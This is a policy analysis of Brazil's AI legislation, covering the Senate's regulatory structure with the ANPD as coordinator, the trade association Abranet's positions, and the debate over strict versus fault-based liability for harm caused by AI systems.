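The Senate gave sectoral regulators more room in December 2024 but kept a central authority. Its bill creates a national system of state bodies, self-regulatory organisations and experts, supervised by the ANPD, as Brasil de Fato reported. Sectoral regulators would make rules for their own fields, and the ANPD would act as "residual regulator" for the rest. It could also set guidelines that sectoral regulators would have to follow. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) examines whether this power conflicts with a residual role. Because the power would put the ANPD above the other regulators, the Senate did not adopt the collective model in the May letter.

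The Senate also kept impact assessments, the public database and the R$50 million ceiling on fines. A presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados also lists provisions on accreditation and certification, and a permanent council for cooperation among regulators. The council would meet part of the business groups' request for coordination.

In December 2025 the president sent Congress a separate bill to establish the national system. *Indicação nº 121/2025*, from the lawyers' institute Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros (IAB), notes that the ANPD had by then become a regulatory agency. The government probably sent its own bill because, under Brazil's constitution, generally only the president can introduce bills that give new duties to federal executive bodies.

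The Chamber held 12 hearings on the Senate's bill between May and September 2025. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) concluded that the hearings pointed to a Brazilian model, less centralised than the EU's but not based on US-style self-regulation. Because there is no Chamber text, Abranet's requests can be compared only with the Senate's version.

The May 2024 letter is the latest clear evidence of Abranet's views on regulatory design. It predates both the Senate's final text and the president's bill, so it is unclear whether Abranet would now accept the ANPD as the coordinating authority for AI.

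## What did Abranet say about liability for harm?

Abranet's 2022 submission takes no position on who should pay when an AI system causes harm. It supports neither fault-based liability, under which a victim must prove negligence or intent, nor strict liability, under which the responsible party pays even if it did nothing wrong. The commission later chose strict liability for the riskiest systems. A consultant speaking for Abranet at a subsequent Senate hearing raised a point relevant to liability, but he did not choose between the two rules either. The Senate dropped the commission's strict liability rule in 2024.

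### What the submission leaves out

Abranet did not mention the liability rule in PL 21/2020, though it wrote six paragraphs on how the law should define AI and criticised the bill's definition. Article 6, VI of the bill required public authorities to base liability rules for AI on fault, unless another law provided otherwise, and to consider each party's actual part in the harm. The same article kept strict liability for harm to consumers. The "article 6, VI" cited in the submission is from the LGPD, and Abranet listed it among provisions on trade secrets.

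According to Gomes's summary, PL 5051/2019, another of the three bills, instead provided that AI systems should only assist human decisions and that the system's supervisor would be liable for any harm. Abranet did not comment on that rule either.

In the submission's section on rights and duties, Abranet asks for caution so that the law avoids duplicate, contradictory or excessive obligations. That request could in principle cover a duty to pay compensation, but Abranet's examples all come from data protection law. Its request for a fair division of costs between low-risk and high-risk AI concerns the cost of complying with the law, not compensation for victims.

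Abranet did not explain why it left liability out. One possible reason is that its members' interests differed, since companies that build AI models and companies that buy them each benefit if the other has to pay for harm.

### What can be inferred from the existing-law argument?

Abranet argued that AI needs no new rule where an existing one applies. Leaving liability to current law would be consistent with this argument, but Abranet did not apply it to liability. Nor does the argument show that Abranet wanted a fault-based rule, because Brazilian law includes both fault-based and strict liability.

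The Civil Code's general rule requires a wrongful act, which normally means negligence or intent. The same article imposes strict liability on activities that by their nature create risks for others. The Consumer Defence Code makes suppliers strictly liable for defective products and services, except for independent professionals such as doctors, who pay only if they were at fault. The liability provisions of the LGPD, the law Abranet cited most, don't specify either rule. The industry confederation CNI read the law as fault-based, but Brazilian lawyers disagree about this.

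Others used the same premise to argue for strict liability. According to the Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal, the research institute Iris told the commission that existing law already provided for strict liability. Anderson Schreiber, a law professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (Uerj), said that AI had created no gap in liability law. He also thought that if Brazilian law favored either rule for a new technology like AI, it would be strict liability, because of the Civil Code's provision on risky activities.

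Abranet's other arguments do not make its position on liability clear. Its request for duties that rise with risk would fit strict liability for dangerous systems and a milder rule for the rest, which is close to what the commission chose. Its preference for case-by-case rules could equally support no special liability rule for AI.

### The liability panel of May 2022

Schreiber spoke at the commission's panel on liability on 13 May 2022, four weeks before Abranet sent its submission. The transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), shows that all four speakers opposed the fault-based default in PL 21/2020. None spoke for a business association, so the panel did little to test the case for that default.

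Schreiber thought the provision was wrong, and also useless because a law that only states a preference needs a later law to put it into effect, and that later law could choose differently. He also opposed any single liability rule for AI, comparing it to having one rule for every use of medical techniques.

Caitlin Mulholland, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, gave the best reason for strict liability. Under a fault-based rule, the victim must show what the developer did wrong, which may be impossible if nobody outside the company can see how the system reached its result. She also suggested compulsory insurance and compensation funds, which could pay victims even if the responsible company had no money.

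Nelson Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute for Civil Liability Studies, disagreed with the usual objection that strict liability gives companies less reason to be careful because they pay either way. He wanted judges to be more favourable to companies that took exceptional care, even under strict liability. He also pointed out that "fault-based" is unclear, since some lawyers take it to mean negligence and others the breach of a legal duty.

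Gisela Sampaio, a professor at Uerj and a practising lawyer, used two examples to show why one rule would not work for everyone involved:

- **A fully self-driving car.** She would hold the manufacturer and the technology supplier strictly liable if she had to choose one rule for them. The owner's position is harder, because it may depend on how autonomous the car was and whether the owner had skipped a software update.
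- **An app that recommends medical treatment.** The doctor makes the final decision and could not escape liability by blaming the app. But under the Consumer Defence Code, the doctor would probably pay only if at fault, while the app's developer could face strict liability.

Sampaio added that an app recommending films can do very little harm. This counts against the view that AI is inherently a risky activity under the Civil Code. A court would still have to look at what each system does.

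### What the written contributions asked for

Civil society groups mostly criticised fault-based liability. The consumer institute Idec wanted compensation regardless of fault for harm from any technology that uses AI. The research centre IP.rec agreed that a fault-based rule could not protect victims properly, but thought strict liability was not ideal for AI either. It proposed an intermediate model it called "transobjective" liability. Lapin wanted different rules depending on the type of AI, its autonomy and the legal relationship between the parties.

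Business groups took roughly two positions on liability. CNI, the insurers' confederation CNSeg, Fiesp, FecomercioSP and the telecoms company TIM supported fault-based liability. CNI cited the number of parties involved in an AI system. Others, including Febraban, Camara-e.net and the 18 associations behind the joint letter that Abranet did not sign, wanted to leave liability to existing law. Abranet's existing-law argument is closest to this second position, but that does not make Abranet one of its supporters.

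ABO2O, an association of companies that sell offline services online, combined the two positions. It did not think a general liability rule for AI was the best approach. If Congress wrote one, ABO2O wanted liability to normally require fault, with strict liability only in specific cases defined in advance. It also wanted to divide liability among operators according to how much control each had over the risk. There is a good argument for this division, since the company that controls a risk can usually do the most to reduce it.

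Brasscom wanted the law to recognise existing civil law and to consider what each party in the chain actually did. Its own submission, *Considerações sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2022), proposed limiting providers' responsibility according to their participation, the context and the technology available. That would protect a company from paying for another company's mistake, but a victim may not know which company made the mistake. The Consumer Defence Code largely avoids this problem by generally letting a consumer claim the full amount from any of the suppliers responsible, who can then settle the shares between themselves.

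Two other business groups proposed rules closer to the commission's eventual choice or to current law. P&D Brasil, an association of technology developers, wanted strict liability for operators of high-risk systems and fault-based liability for everything else. The online advertising association IAB Brasil wanted strict liability towards consumers and fault-based liability between companies.

The academic contributors Aires and PUCRS supported fault-based liability as a way to encourage good governance, but would give it priority only where neither opaque algorithms nor trade secrets were an obstacle. Abranet had asked the commission to protect trade secrets. Under the Aires and PUCRS proposal, a company that relied on that protection could lose the benefit of a fault-based rule.

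### What the commission chose

The commission tied liability to its risk categories. A provider or operator would have to fully repair any harm its system caused, however autonomous the system was. Liability would be strict for high-risk and excessive-risk systems. For all others, the law would presume fault, so the company would have to prove that it was not at fault.

In its covering memorandum, the commission explains this as part of the draft's general approach of making rules stricter as risk rises. Speakers at its June seminar had offered more specific reasons. Mafalda Miranda Barbosa, a Portuguese law professor, said that strict liability might not suit AI that poses no special danger. Eike Gräf described a planned EU directive to ease the burden of proof, because victims often cannot tell whether a system was defective or who was responsible. The company using the system is better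 placed to find out. The European Commission proposed that directive in September 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

Under the draft, a company would not be liable if it proved that it had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it. It would also avoid liability if it proved that the harm was entirely the fault of the victim or a third party, or came from an unforeseeable outside event.

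Business groups got part of what they wanted on dividing liability. The draft made companies strictly liable only "to the extent of their participation in the damage". It left unclear how this limit fits with the duty to repair the harm in full. If a hospital and a software developer both contributed to an injury, a court might let the patient claim full compensation from either one, or only a share from each.

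The Consumer Defence Code would still apply to consumers, so the draft would have changed the law most for victims who are not consumers. Suppose the fraud model at the payments firm from the earlier example wrongly blocks a customer's payment and wrongly freezes a shop's account, and a court does not treat the shop as a consumer.

| Text | The customer's claim | The shop's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Strict liability if the service was defective | Fault-based, unless a court considers the activity risky |
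| PL 21/2020 | Strict liability, limited to the firm's actual part in the harm | Fault-based by default |
| Commission's draft | Consumer Defence Code still applies | Presumed fault, or strict liability if the model is high-risk |
| Senate's 2024 text | Consumer Defence Code still applies | Civil Code, with the burden of proof reversed in some cases |

Under current law, the shop would usually have to show that the firm had been careless in building or checking the model. The commission's draft would have required the firm to show that it had been careful, which should be easier because the firm has the test results and logs.

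### What Abranet's consultant said in October 2023

On 26 October 2023, the Senate's special AI committee held a hearing on central aspects of AI regulation, including liability. Carlos Affonso de Souza spoke for Abranet as its consultant. He had also been on the programme of the 2022 hearings, but as a representative of Uerj and ITS Rio. In 2023 he was commenting on PL 2338/2023, which was written after Abranet's submission.

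The transcript in Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023) shows that Souza's main point on responsibility was about who counts as an AI company under the bill. He thought its two roles, provider and operator, were too few to cover everyone who develops, trains, customises, sells or maintains AI. In particular, he asked where the developers of foundation models fit in, which are general-purpose models, such as GPT and Llama, that other companies adapt for their own products.

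Souza did not connect this point to liability, but it matters there because the bill made only providers and operators liable. Suppose a startup adapts a foundation model to screen job applicants, and an employer uses the product. The startup is probably the provider, and the employer is the operator. If the product discriminates because of the original model, it is unclear whether the model's developer would be a second provider or have no liability under the bill.

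Souza took no side between strict and fault-based liability. Adriana Rollo, who spoke just before him for the International Association of Artificial Intelligence, had attacked the bill's liability rules at length. Souza noted that an earlier speaker had already raised the problem of the two roles, but he did not mention Rollo's criticism of strict liability. His silence does not mean he disagreed with her, since he had said he would try to avoid subjects that others had already covered.

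Rollo's best argument concerned contracts between companies. Two businesses can negotiate who pays for harm, and the AI supplier may be a startup selling to a much larger customer. She saw no reason to give that customer the protection the law gives consumers. The commission's draft would have changed this part of the law most. Her argument is weaker when the victim has no contract with either company, such as a pedestrian injured by a self-driving car.

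Some of her other arguments were less convincing. She compared AI developers to a knife manufacturer, who does not pay when someone uses a knife to hurt another person. But a manufacturer can be liable for a defective knife, and an AI system can cause harm through errors even when no one misuses it. She also described a tool that reads medical reports to speed up breast cancer treatment as having "zero risk", although misreading a report could delay a patient's treatment.

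Souza also made requests unrelated to liability. He wanted Congress, the government and the courts to coordinate their work on AI, a request he presented as Abranet's recent position. He also wanted a deeper debate on copyright and a more neutral term than "person affected" by AI, because he thought AI would soon affect everyone every day.

### The Senate's 2024 text and the Chamber

The Senate removed the commission's two-part rule before approving the bill in December 2024. The approved bill leaves harm to consumers under the Consumer Defence Code and other harm under the Civil Code and any special laws. To decide which liability rule applies, courts would consider the system's autonomy, its level of risk, and whether the parties already have their own liability rule.

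This is close to what Febraban and the joint business letter requested in 2022, and it is consistent with Abranet's argument about existing law. But it is not a fault-based rule, because a court could still find that a high-risk system is a risky activity under the Civil Code and impose strict liability. Companies would find the outcome harder to predict than under the commission's draft, which linked strict liability to a list of uses.

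A judge would have to reverse the burden of proof if the victim was in a weak position compared with the company, or if the way the system works made the case excessively hard to prove. The shop in the example would lose the automatic presumption of fault, but it could argue for a reversal on the grounds that it had no way to examine the fraud model.

The Senate also replaced the roles of provider and operator with those of developer, distributor and deployer. The change makes it clearer where the creator of a foundation model fits in the bill, but it does not specify how much the developer should pay if another company's changes to the model contributed to the harm.

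The Chamber of Deputies does not appear to have published its own liability rules, so deputies could still keep the Senate's reference to existing law, return to the commission's stricter approach or write something different.
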